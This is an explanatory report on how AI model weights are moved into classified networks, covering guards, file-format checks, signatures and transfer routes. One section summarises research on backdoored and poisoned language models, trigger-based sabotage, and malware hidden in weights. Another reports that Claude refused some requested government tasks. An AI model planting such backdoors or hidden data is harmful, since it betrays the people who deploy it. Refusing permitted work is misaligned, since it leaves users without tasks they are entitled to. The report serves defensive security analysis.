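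The other techniques don't help much either. Rebuilding makes a document safer by removing its active content, but a program consists of active content. Two independent filters may both confirm that a program is well formed without determining its purpose. OPSWAT says that disk images, installers, container archives and firmware are difficult or impossible to inspect with traditional tools because of their size, structure or opacity. It recommends that staff examine such files in an isolated area, which it calls a toxic handling environment, to avoid exposing the high side to them.

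The serving software in a model release often comes as a container archive, so it belongs in this group. Reviewers can inspect its source code on the low side, but the decision at the boundary depends largely on evidence of who built the file and whether anyone has altered it since. Office documents and PDFs are easier because a guard can take them apart and rebuild them. A weights file is awkward because its layout is simple but nobody can read its contents.

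The Australian Cyber Security Centre says designers should limit the number of data types a system accepts. More complex data lowers confidence in the checks and raises the risk of leaks and imported malware.

### Adding a file type

When users need to import a new type of file, someone has to supply a filter for it. Under the redundancy rule, a US guard should have at least two filters for each type, written independently. That is easy for JPEG, which many companies' software can read. But a new AI file format may have only one mature library, in which case a vendor would have to write another from scratch.

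Adam describes three ways for a Defense Department programme to get a guard that handles its data.

| Approach | When it applies | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | A listed product can handle the data, perhaps with new rules or a new schema | Usually the fastest and cheapest option, with the lowest approval risk |
| Buy and modify | The programme has its own protocols or data formats | Testing of the modified guard in a certified laboratory |
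| Build | No listed product will do, even with modifications | At least two to five years, millions of dollars and laboratory testing |

After the filter is tested, its use still has to be approved. In Australia, accepting the risk of one use does not automatically cover another. A new use can weaken protections that worked well for the old one, so the owner has to assess the system again. US approvals are tied to particular data types, and Adam notes that a deployment may need the agreement of several authorising officials.

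Vendors can take a partial shortcut with the Data Format Description Language (DFDL), in which an engineer describes a file format instead of programming a filter for it. The description might state that each record begins with a two-digit length, followed by that number of letters. An existing program such as Apache Daffodil uses the description to read the file and convert it to XML, a standard text format for which guards already have filters. If the data doesn't fit the description, the conversion fails.

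The Apache Software Foundation's *DFDL Cyber Use Case* (2025) argues that these descriptions "are not software" and that adding a data type to a certified device is therefore only a configuration change. In an announcement from the Apache Software Foundation, a maker of Raise the Bar products says that DFDL lets its guards support new types without further lengthy laboratory testing. The Air Force's guard has a similar feature, which the laboratory advertises as requiring no code changes.

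This could save a lot of time, but mostly at the laboratory stage. Adam lists a separate test for rulesets, and the owner still has to accept the risk of the new flow. DFDL also suits data with a regular structure. *Apache Daffodil for Network Traffic Validation*, for instance, examines using it to generate checks for traffic associated with military vehicles. DFDL can describe where the instructions in a compiled program are stored, but not whether they are harmful. If a guard used Daffodil for both of its supposedly independent filters, the filters would share the same flaws.

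### Protection and delay

Guards need more testing than ordinary office software because one bad guard can expose an entire network. The White House fact sheet on the 2022 memorandum warned that adversaries can seek to use cross-domain solutions to reach classified networks. An expert quoted in Duo's *Biden Memo Orders Cybersecurity Mandates for National Security Systems* said that "egregious compromises" in this area had seriously hurt national security in the past. The expert named no incident, and without public cases it is hard to judge how much harm weak guards have done.

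The complaint is that the testing makes guards expensive and slow to change. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* welcomes the programme overall but says customers will notice effects on cost, performance and procedures, and some vendors will leave the market. Owl sells this equipment, so it has an interest in explaining higher prices. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre also says that running a cross-domain system is likely to cost significantly more than running other systems of similar size. The centre lists lost efficiency and missed opportunities among the results of running one badly.

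Some of the delay comes from individual files sitting in quarantine. John Meyer of the contractor Arcfield says in Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity* that newer guards can clean an infected document and send it on, so work doesn't stop. Cleaning doesn't help with a program, which may have no safe version to recover.

Delay can also reduce security. Adam lists fewer malware infections and leaks from removable media among the reasons to install a guard. If a guard blocks a file that people urgently need, they may go back to carrying it on a disc, possibly with fewer checks. While a security patch waits months for a new filter, the known flaw it fixes remains on the high side.

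US officials are pushing agencies to replace their local guards with shared services run by approved providers, including DISA and some cloud companies. One new filter could then serve many users, and fewer teams would have to maintain guards. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that systems that try to meet everyone's needs are harder to verify and have more connections for attackers to target.

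## What inspection can establish about a weights file

A weights file has a simpler structure than a Word document. In the safer formats, it is a short table of contents followed by a very long run of numbers, and a filter can confirm that the table accounts for every byte. A file that passes is much less likely to compromise the computer that loads it. But the check reveals almost nothing about how the model will behave, so staff on the high side also have to know who made the file and test the model.

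### Files that run code and files that hold numbers

Developers write most AI software in Python, and for years they saved models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing almost any object. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. These instructions can look up a function by name and call it. This is useful for complicated objects, but it also lets whoever wrote the file choose a function that runs operating-system commands as soon as someone loads the model. A guard therefore has to treat a pickle file as a program.

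PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, uses pickle in its traditional file format. Since early 2025, it has by default blocked calls to functions outside an approved list when loading such a file. But an operator can turn this restriction off, and it only works if the loading software has no flaws.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, designed the safetensors format to replace pickle. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, the file contains nothing to execute, only a header in JSON, a plain-text data format, followed by raw numbers. The loading library rejects headers over 100 MB so that a malformed file can't use up the computer's memory.

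GGUF, a popular format for running models on local machines, also contains no executable code. According to a description on Mintlify, a documentation site, a GGUF file starts with the letters "GGUF", a version number, and counts of the blocks of numbers and the descriptive entries. The entries come next, then a description of each block, some padding and the numbers. According to Debian's *GGUF* page, a copy of the specification, the file contains everything needed to load the model. A guard therefore has more to check than in a safetensors file. The descriptive entries can include a template for arranging users' messages, written in a small programming language, which a reviewer should read as code.

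A developer with an old pickle file can convert it to safetensors before sending it, but the converter normally has to load the pickle file first. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a security firm's review of the safetensors library, lists a flaw in the PyTorch conversion tool that let a malicious file run code. Conversion should therefore be done on the low side, on a machine that operators can wipe afterwards.

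### Checking a 140-byte file

A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that hold the length of the header, according to the library's documentation on docs.rs. The header comes next, and the rest is data. The header lists each tensor (a block of numbers, such as a matrix) with its number type, its shape and the positions where it starts and ends.

Suppose a tiny model has two tensors. Tensor *a* is a matrix with two rows and three columns of 16-bit numbers, and tensor *b* is a list of two 32-bit numbers. The header is 112 characters long:

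```json
{"a":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,12]},"b":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[12,20]}}
```

A filter can check the whole file in four steps.

| Bytes in the file | Contents | What the filter checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 112 | The header fits inside the file and is below the size limit |
| 8–119 | The header | It starts with "{", is valid JSON and has only the expected entries |
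| 120–131 | Tensor *a* | 2 × 3 numbers × 2 bytes = 12 bytes, which matches positions 0 to 12 |
| 132–139 | Tensor *b* | 2 numbers × 4 bytes = 8 bytes, which matches positions 12 to 20 |

According to a second docs.rs page, positions are counted from the start of the data, not the start of the file, so tensor *a* starts at byte 120. The filter must also confirm that the first tensor starts at position 0, that each later tensor starts where the previous one ends, and that the last one ends where the file does. Here 8 + 112 + 20 = 140, the length of the file, so no bytes are left over. If the file were 145 bytes long, five bytes would belong to no tensor and the filter should reject it.

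The same arithmetic works for a real model. A developer writing on Zenn, a programming blog site, printed a 30,368-byte header whose first tensor is a 49,152 by 576 matrix of 32-bit numbers, at byte positions 0 to 113,246,208. Each number takes 4 bytes, and 49,152 × 576 × 4 is exactly 113,246,208. A filter has to read every byte only to compute the hash. It can do this arithmetic from the header and the file size alone, so even the 600 GB example file would take seconds.

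Leftover bytes matter because they can make a file valid in two formats. One program might open such a file, called a polyglot, as a model, while another opens it as an archive with software inside. Trail of Bits examined polyglots in 2023, and the model format's rules now forbid gaps in the data.

Trail of Bits also warned that two programs might read the same odd header differently. If a header listed tensor *a* twice with different positions, the guard might check the first entry while the high-side software loaded the second. The rules now forbid duplicates, but not every JSON reader enforces this, so a careful filter would reject any header that departs from one exact form. It would also limit free text, because the header may include a metadata entry and the 100 MB header allowance leaves room for a large amount of unrelated text.

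A programmer could write a safetensors checker in a few hundred lines, so the US requirement for two independently written cross-domain filters should be easier to meet for safetensors than for most new formats.

The numbers are much harder to restrict. Trail of Bits noted that the library doesn't check for exceptional values, such as infinity or the code for "not a number", which can spread through a model's calculations and ruin its answers. A filter could reject them, but only 2,048 of the 65,536 possible values of a standard 16-bit number are exceptional, so about 97% of random values would pass. By comparison, almost every random string fails the check on a 20-character position report. In a coarsely rounded file, every pattern of bits is typically a valid weight.

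### Hidden triggers and hidden data

A weights file can pass every structural check and still contain a model trained to misbehave when it encounters a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code in most circumstances but insert flaws when the prompt contained a particular detail. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Training the models on examples of their own bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to detect.

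A model may contain a trigger that its developer doesn't know about. Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant one. The number was roughly the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models were trained on over 20 times as much text. This trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and it is unclear whether so few documents could plant something subtler.

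Detection also has theoretical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of querying will reveal. For some simple types of model, even full access to the weights doesn't expose the backdoor. The proof about weights doesn't extend to large language models, so a reliable detector for those may still be possible.

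In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) measured the internal activity of models with planted triggers and could usually tell when one was about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted the triggers themselves. Their method also requires the model to be running, so it might work as a monitor on the high side but would not be much use in a guard.

An attacker can also hide ordinary data among the weights, because changing the last digit of a weight usually makes no noticeable difference. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) hid 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB image-recognition model, which lost less than 1% of its accuracy. One bit hidden in every thousandth weight of a trillion-parameter model would total 125 MB, whereas a valid position report could carry at most 52 bits of an attacker's choosing.

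Data hidden in this way does nothing by itself, because the serving software treats it as part of the weights. An attacker would need another program on the high side to extract and run it. The hidden data is therefore a less urgent threat than a pickle file, but it is another reason to control the serving software as strictly as the weights.

### Why scanning and cleaning do little

An attacker can scramble hidden code so that antivirus programs don't recognise it. VirusTotal runs files through many antivirus engines, and none of them flagged the models in *EvilModel*. A trigger gives antivirus programs even less to recognise because it isn't code. Pickle files and the serving software are still worth scanning.

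Keyword search produces false alarms. If a filter looks for a five-letter code name and ignores case, each letter matches two of the 256 possible byte values, so the chance of a match at any given position is one in 128⁵, or about one in 34 billion. If the weights resemble random bytes, a 600 GB file will contain about 17 matches by chance.

A text search also misses secret documents that a model has memorised, because the model doesn't store them as letters. The search could find nothing, and the model might still recite a document when a user asks the right question.

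With a picture or a Word document, a guard can avoid much of this by building a clean copy. The equivalent for a model would be to read all the numbers and write them to a new file, perhaps in a different format. If the numbers stay the same, the model should behave the same way, but any hidden trigger and any data hidden in the last digits would also survive. As with a rebuilt document, the new file would no longer match the developer's signature. A developer could allow for this by signing a hash of each tensor's type, shape and numbers as well as a hash of the whole file. The tensor hashes would then still match if the guard rewrote the header.

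Rounding the weights again, known as re-quantising, would destroy most data hidden in their last digits. For example, a filter that rounds to the nearest tenth would store weights of 0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04 as 7, 3, −1 and 0, which the serving software turns back into 0.70, 0.30, −0.10 and 0. Across a trillion weights, these small changes can alter the model's answers. The example file already averages only 4.8 bits a weight, so further rounding would probably reduce the model's quality noticeably. A trained trigger may well survive the rounding, as most of the model's other abilities do.

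Rounding a model's weights can cause harm. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2025) produced models that behaved normally at full precision but wrote insecure code after conversion to common GGUF formats. Testing the full-precision models would not have revealed the problem. Any conversion or re-quantisation should therefore be done before the final tests, and those tests should use the exact file that will run on the high side.

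### What a signature adds

A guard can't evaluate the weights themselves, so it helps to know where they came from. The developer can use a secret key to sign the manifest, the list of file hashes sent with the release. The high side checks the signature with the matching public key before it compares the hashes, so an attacker can't get an altered weight accepted by writing a new manifest to match.

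The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in 2025. The tool signs all of a model's files together, so a substituted tokenizer would fail the check, as would altered weights. Operators can sign with ordinary keys or certificates, and a disconnected network can check these signatures without contacting an outside service.

In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the NSA and partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain advise operators to confirm the origin and integrity of model files with signatures and hashes. They also recommend inspecting imported models in a secure development area before deployment and testing a model again after any modification.

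A valid signature does not guarantee that a model is safe or current. If someone poisoned the training data, the developer would sign the resulting model in good faith. Someone who stole the secret key could sign files that the high side would accept until it learned of the theft. A signature also stays valid after the developer withdraws that version of the model, so the high side needs an up-to-date list of acceptable versions as well as a public key. The list and the key can travel to the high side like any other small file, but the first public key has to arrive by a route that the high side already trusts.

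There is little public evidence of guards that filter weights files. *Secure AI Data Aggregation and Model Transfer*, a webinar notice from the vendor Everfox, advertises a session on importing safetensors and GGUF files into classified environments, checking signatures on the high side and using one model to monitor another. It names no filter and gives no test results. The structural checks are simple enough that vendors may well offer them, but the emphasis on signatures and monitoring suggests that Everfox doesn't expect a filter to establish whether a model is safe.

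### Testing before approval

The best public account of how the Pentagon tests a model comes from its dispute with Anthropic. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it for operational use. They run security tests, give the model prompts that mimic real tasks, and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this evaluation and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. This account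 rests on Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not dispute. Judge Rita Lin's summary does not give a pass mark or the number of prompts.

Under this arrangement, a dishonest developer couldn't rig the tests, but the testers know less than the developer about how the model was trained and where it tends to fail.

Testing works well for finding faults that show up in ordinary use. If a model gives acceptable answers to all 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, the testers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in 10,000 prompts of that kind. Testing would quickly reveal a restriction that blocks a common military task.

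A deliberately hidden trigger is much harder to find. If it consists of five words in a set order, from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities. Trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about ten billion years. Testers would do better to guess likely triggers, such as dates, place names and weapon names, but they could never be sure they had guessed them all.

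This bears on the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a March 2026 memo that the department would run "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Judge Lin observed that the government hadn't explained in its record why testing before deployment would fail to find hidden biases. The research on triggers suggests one possible reason, but it applies to any company's model. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August 2026.

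### The appeals court and the next version

A month later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court sided with the Pentagon under a different law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk. Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into the model, and that these had stopped Claude more than once from performing tasks government users requested.

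The government's briefs repeatedly cited one such episode, which had troubled Judge Lin less. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model rather than the version for national security users. Lin found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

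The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The law before Lin concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The law before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who may "manipulate" how a product is designed or run in a way that denies or disrupts its use. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a trade association's critique, the majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something with skill, which doesn't require a bad motive.

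Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account that quotes the opinion at length.

Inspecting the current file could not resolve that concern, because it is about future files. The Pentagon can test a new version and reject it if it has unwanted restrictions, but it would then have to keep the old version or use another supplier. The argument is strongest for a customer that depends heavily on one developer. It also applies to every developer that trains its own models, although the majority could cite Anthropic's refusal of a contract term as a reason to worry about Anthropic in particular.

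Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and the law's other verbs, and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, the law doesn't apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

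Her reading would confine the law roughly to the design changes that are hardest to find by testing. The majority's reading also covers open restrictions, which a customer can read in a contract or discover with a few prompts. CCIA, which had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that the ruling could turn a defence against malicious foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so the two rulings can both stand. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* page, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November 2026.

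## The routes in use: media carried by hand and cloud transfer services

An agency that doesn't run its own guard has two main ways to bring a model onto a classified network. Its staff can carry the files in on discs or a drive, or they can use a cloud service whose provider runs the guard. Defense Unicorns is a company that packages software for isolated networks. Its *Airgap Deployments Are Like Camping* reports that physically isolated sites often get their software on CDs or a portable hard drive, while cloud environments often have a cross-domain solution.

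On either route, the release has to be complete when it leaves the low side, because an installer on an isolated network can't download missing components from the internet. Packaging tools such as Zarf, which Defense Unicorns describes, bundle a program with all the other software it needs. If the serving software arrives without one of its libraries, the 600 GB of weights sent with it can't be used until another transfer brings the missing library.

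### Permission to carry data across

Under the Department of Defense's cross-domain policy, the authorizing official, who accepts the risk of operating a system, decides whether staff may use removable media to move data between domains. Any deputy named to make these decisions must hold the rank of colonel or its equivalent. Only designated staff may make the transfers, and their organisation must have a documented programme for buying, using and disposing of the media.

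Contractors that hold classified information answer to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which calls a person in this role a data transfer agent. DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent Authorization Form* (2020) needs three signatures. A manager requests the appointment, the agent accepts responsibility for following the procedures, and a security officer certifies that the agent has been briefed on the risks. The form mainly covers taking information out of a classified system.

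STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), a copy of a Defense Department checklist, tells inspectors to confirm that every machine on SIPRNet, the Secret network, has writing to removable media turned off by default. Device-control software enforces any exceptions, and a security manager keeps a list of the people the authorizing official has approved. An import only requires the Secret machine to read a disc, so this default doesn't prevent one, but the site still needs approved written procedures for any use of removable media.

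### One disc's journey

Suppose a contractor wants to install an AI developer's 8 GB adapter on its Secret system. The file fits on one Blu-ray disc. For a low-to-high transfer, the *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020) requires a log entry, two scans for malicious software and a test of the disc's write protection.

A user asks for the file and gives a reason. The transfer agent checks that the system's owner has approved this version of the adapter, downloads it to an unclassified machine and copies it to a blank disc. The agent then scans the disc for the first time, still on the unclassified side.

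After carrying the disc to the Secret machine, the agent tests whether that machine can write to it. If the machine can, everyone must handle the disc as Secret from then on, even if it holds only the adapter. Otherwise, malicious software could copy secrets into the disc's empty space, and the agent could unknowingly carry them out.

The second scan is done on the Secret system, before the agent loads the file. DCSA recommends a different vendor's scanner where possible, for much the same reason that a guard needs independent filters. The scans mainly protect against a malicious program that arrives with the weights.

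The agent then loads the adapter and completes the log. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026), a good entry records who authorised the transfer, what moved, where it came from and went, and when, why and how. Australian staff must check all the logs for Secret and Top Secret systems at least once a month, partly to spot unusual patterns that might indicate someone is smuggling in malicious code. US contractors on SIPRNet have had to keep a more specific record for documents leaving the network, which includes the file's size and the serial number of the computer that made the disc, according to the Defense Security Service's *DSS CTO 10 133 Guidance Checklist*.

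A Defense Department rule reproduced by STIG Viewer (2016) set a stricter procedure for flash drives. Staff moving data between classification levels had to scan the drive with the NSA's File Sanitization Tool, set it to read-only if possible, and scan the file again with the destination network's software. Once they no longer needed the data on the drive, they wiped it with a companion program, Magik Eraser. No other method of using flash media for such transfers was approved at the time.

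Staff can't wipe a write-once disc, but DCSA requires them to destroy it only if it contains classified information. The disc carrying the adapter could therefore go back to an ordinary office if it had passed the write-protection test.

The disc may also need a cleared courier, depending on the classification of the system it comes from. An unclassified disc remains unclassified on its way to a Secret room. If the same contractor later takes the adapter from the Secret system to a Top Secret one, the new disc is Secret from the start. Under DCSA's template for moving classified equipment, for example, a security officer authorises each courier by name, and the courier gets a security briefing and a list of emergency telephone numbers.

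### What a person can check in a file of numbers

Human reviewers can do little to check model weights before they leave a classified system. DCSA authorises five formats for export: plain text, web pages and three kinds of image. Reviewers must look at the whole of each file, because a sample might miss something. For other kinds of file, DCSA says sensitivity "cannot generally be determined without intensive technical analysis", so reviewers must assume the file is classified. Its examples are databases, compressed archives and compiled programs, but weights files clearly belong in the same group.

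As a result, a contractor can carry the adapter onto a Secret system but, under the standard procedures, couldn't carry it off again as an unclassified file, even if nobody had changed it.

Imports are easier to approve because the reviewer isn't looking for secrets. The main question is whether this is the file that the system's owner agreed to accept, and a careful person can answer most of it. For the 600 GB example, the reviewer can:

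- compare the version number with the approved request and with the latest list of withdrawn versions
- count the 75 pieces, and check their sizes and hashes against the signed manifest
- confirm that the weights are in a format such as safetensors
- read the configuration, the system prompt, the template for users' messages and any installation scripts
- look for files that the manifest doesn't mention.

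These small text files are worth reading because they can change what the model does or run commands on the machine that installs it. Anyone who opens the file would easily notice, for example, a system prompt instruction to ignore certain subjects.

A reviewer cannot check a model by reading its weights. Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take about 31,700 years, and the reviewer would still not know how the model behaves. A signature on the transfer form therefore means only that the right file arrived through the right procedure.

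### How many discs a model needs

Dividing 600 GB by the capacity of a disc gives the minimum number of discs needed for the example file. In practice the number is higher, because the file comes in 75 pieces of 8 GB. Each piece is too big for a CD or an ordinary DVD, so the transfer agent would have to cut it into 12 parts for CDs or two for DVDs. A 100 GB Blu-ray disc holds 12 whole pieces, so six discs would hold 72 and the remaining three would need a seventh.

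| Medium | Capacity | Fewest needed for 600 GB | Needed if the agent divides each piece evenly or keeps it whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 700 MB | 858 | 900 |
| Single-layer DVD | 4.7 GB | 128 | 150 |
| Blu-ray disc | 100 GB | 6 | 7 |
| Portable drive | 1 TB | 1 | 1 |

With 858 CDs, the agent would have to do 1,716 scans and 858 write-protection tests, and some of the discs would probably be unreadable. If each disc independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance that every disc worked would be about one in 5,600 for the 858 CDs, 28% for 128 DVDs and 94% for six Blu-ray discs. The agent can improve the odds by reading each disc back on the low side before leaving and by carrying a second copy. Hand delivery has one advantage over a diode here, because the person who discovers a bad disc may also be able to make a new one.

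A drive is much more convenient than a disc but harder to control. Most drives are writable, so a drive that has been in a Secret machine may have to stay on the high side. A drive also has its own processor and built-in software, which an ordinary file scan doesn't examine. Some sites will therefore insist on discs.

The 8 GB adapter needs only 12 CDs or two DVDs, and a new system prompt takes a tiny part of one CD. A developer whose customer relies on discs therefore has a good reason to send new weights only for faults that need them.

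Frequent small updates are also tiring to carry by hand. Everfox says that administrators spend more time copying files to and from USB drives as the number of Windows updates grows, and that the malware checks are often inadequate. It sells a program that exports updates from an outside server and imports them to a server on the isolated network through one of its cross-domain products. Everfox therefore has an interest in making manual transfers sound bad, but its basic point is hard to dispute, because each trip takes roughly the same effort however small the patch.

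### Amazon's transfer service

Cloud transfer services are meant to replace media carried by hand. AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020) describes one such service, Diode, as a cloud-based cross-domain solution. A customer puts a file into S3, AWS's ordinary storage service, on the low side. The customer, or a program acting for the customer, then sends a request to Diode. AWS's system inspects the file and moves it to storage on the high side. The customer doesn't have to handle a disc or maintain a guard.

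The example model would go through as 75 stored files and a signed manifest. A script could request all 76 transfers, and software on the high side could check the hashes as the files arrived.

Before offering Diode, AWS had to get a security plan approved under the US intelligence community's risk-management process, and a joint government team tested the service against NIST's controls. AWS says this review makes it much easier for new customers to start using the service. In 2020, companies could use Diode only to supply the US government with data or services. An AI developer delivering a model to an agency would meet that condition.

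According to AWS's *Sample Architectures*, Diode moves multiple file types and has an option for compiled code, so developers can transfer new versions of their programs as they finish them. Since filters can't determine whether a program is safe, officials must have accepted other evidence, presumably including who built it and what tests it passed. A safetensors file is easier to check than a compiled program, so there is no obvious reason in principle to refuse it. AWS doesn't say whether the service has a filter for weights.

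AWS now marks both descriptions as historical. On its current page about the AWS Secret cloud, it announces a second Secret region and access for cleared companies, but gives no limits on the size or type of incoming files. Customers can presumably get the limits from their account managers.

After a model reaches AWS's Secret storage, an agency that runs it on its own servers may still need to copy it there. DataSync, which became available in the Secret region in May 2025 (AWS, 2025), copies files between cloud storage and a customer's own equipment and checks that they arrive intact. Both ends are on the Secret side, so this transfer doesn't cross a boundary between classification levels.

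### Citadel

The best public example of a cloud service replacing discs comes from DISA's Citadel environment, a software factory, or shared set of tools that teams use to write, test and release programs. One part of Citadel works at Impact Level 5 and another at Impact Level 6. In June 2025 Mohseni announced that DISA had approval to use the "Amazon Web Services Cross-Domain Solution" to transfer data between them.

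Teams no longer have to carry CDs between two parts of the same factory, and they can make sending a program to the Secret side another step in their release process. This matters most for teams that release often, since they would have made the most discs.

It is less clear what the approval means for AI models, because the announcement is about software and doesn't mention weights. It also doesn't give a transfer speed, maximum file size or list of file types, or say whether the service is Diode or something newer. A service that can transfer a gigabyte-sized program may not be able to transfer a 600 GB model.

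### Update systems from Palantir and Google

Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, manages its releases with a system called Apollo. According to Palantir's *Introduction*, Apollo handles upgrades on both connected and isolated networks. In October 2022 the company received authorisation to run a Secret cloud service, and Palantir (2023) says it uses one deployment model across its networks to meet the requirements at that level.

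Everfox's *Accelerating Software Adoption through Secure Pathways* (2025), a brochure for a joint product with Palantir, gives the most detailed public description of such a system. Palantir's Apollo packs a release into a bundle on the low side. Palantir's Binary Transfer Service scans the bundle for viruses and other security problems, then writes and signs a record describing it. An Everfox guard or diode moves the bundle across. On the high side, the transfer service checks the signed record and repeats both scans. Another copy of Apollo then unpacks the release.

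This is much the same routine that the transfer agent follows with a disc: scan, move, scan again and keep a record. The signed record is a useful addition because it shows that the bundle went through the low-side process. The developer's signature doesn't show this, so a high-side operator would want both.

Everfox also says that the NSA's cross-domain office has a separate set of rules for transferring "software artifacts", the files that make up a program. Outsiders can't read the rules, but because they exist, vendors don't have to treat each program as a special case. It is unclear whether weights count as software artifacts. If they do, a developer could use a route that officials have already accepted, but if they count as data, someone may have to approve a new data type and supply filters for it.

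Palantir built the current transfer service for containers, the packages in which much modern server software arrives, and anything else needs custom work. The model's serving software would fit well in containers. A developer could also pack the weights into them, but the guard and scanners would then have to handle far larger packages than usual and unpack them before checking the format inside.

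Palantir also plans to take NVIDIA's Nemotron models into isolated US government networks, according to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*. These are open models, whose weights anyone can download, so an agency can get the files and test them without the developer's help, and compare the hash of its copy with other people's. The weights still have to cross the boundary, however, and NVIDIA doesn't say how they will.

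Google sells a portable computer system, or appliance, that can work without any connection to Google or the internet. Google Cloud's *Transfer data* describes a tool that copies software updates and new programs onto the appliance, and copies customer data and logs off it. Customers can start each transfer by hand or schedule transfers at regular intervals. The tool can copy any kind of data and does not appear to be a cross-domain guard, so a customer moving files between classification levels would still need an approved way to inspect them.

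For unclassified but sensitive work at Impact Level 5, Google Cloud tells customers to remove the hardware keys that unlock the appliance's disks before transporting it. Customers must label the keys according to their classification and ship them separately, so that a thief can't read the appliance's contents. Google also warns that the appliance has limited storage. That could be a problem for a large model, since keeping the old version while installing a new one would take 1.2 TB in the running example.

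### One approval for many users

Cloud services save work on approvals as well as on handling discs. The Department of Defense requires its organisations to use an existing shared transfer service, which it calls an enterprise service, if one meets their needs. Each service's authorisation covers particular classification levels, data types, filters and directions of flow. A new customer whose files fit within that authorisation needs an agreement with the provider but no further approval to move them between networks.

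The first agency to send AI model weights through a shared service will probably have the hardest time. If the service isn't authorised to carry weights, the provider may have to add filters, and the department's working group has to review the change. The next agency can then send weights of the same type through the same filters without going back to the group. The group's chair can issue a temporary approval within 24 to 48 hours for mission-critical needs that can't wait for the normal process.

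The U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* (2025) requires units to get commercial cloud transfer services through a single office, the Enterprise Cloud Management Agency, using its request forms. These services were already available for Impact Levels 2 to 6. In the policy, the Army's chief information officer wrote that existing processes had weakened the Army's ability to approve and deliver cross-domain systems quickly. A unit that uses another cloud transfer service without a waiver can immediately lose permission to operate on the network.

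This could speed up routine requests, since the office already knows the services and their approvals. For a unit with an unusual request, the only alternative is to seek a waiver from the chief information officer. An AI developer also can't choose the transfer service that best suits its systems and offer it directly to an Army customer.

The memo keeps the Raise the Bar requirements in force, so cloud transfers must still follow the rules on filters. It also leaves out a good deal of the Army, because it doesn't cover special access programmes, tactical systems, the Top Secret network for sensitive intelligence, or equipment that units run on their own premises. Users there may have their own cross-domain guards, but some will continue to carry discs.

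### Dependence on the provider

An agency that uses a shared service lets the provider operate the filters, schedule maintenance and decide when to invest in support for a new file type. If the service breaks down, everyone who depends on it has to wait or go back to discs, and an office that stopped using discs years ago may no longer have trained transfer agents. Defense Department policy calls for at least 12 months' notice before a provider closes a shared service. That is enough time to move document transfers to another guard, but it may be tight for an AI programme that needs a guard with filters for weights.

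A flaw in a shared guard can affect many more networks than a flaw in a local one. A cloud provider may run the guard and the storage on both the low and high sides. Its cleared staff can then see both ends of a transfer, which the developer can't, but a dishonest employee or a stolen password could do more damage.

An agency can run its own guard and still use the cloud. In one of AWS's sample designs, a file moves from the first cloud region to the customer's data centre, passes through the customer's guard and is uploaded to a second region. The agency can choose its own filters and doesn't have to wait for the provider to support model weights. But it has to staff and maintain the guard, which AWS says takes a lot of labour and time.

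## Size and frequency: how long a model update takes from release to use

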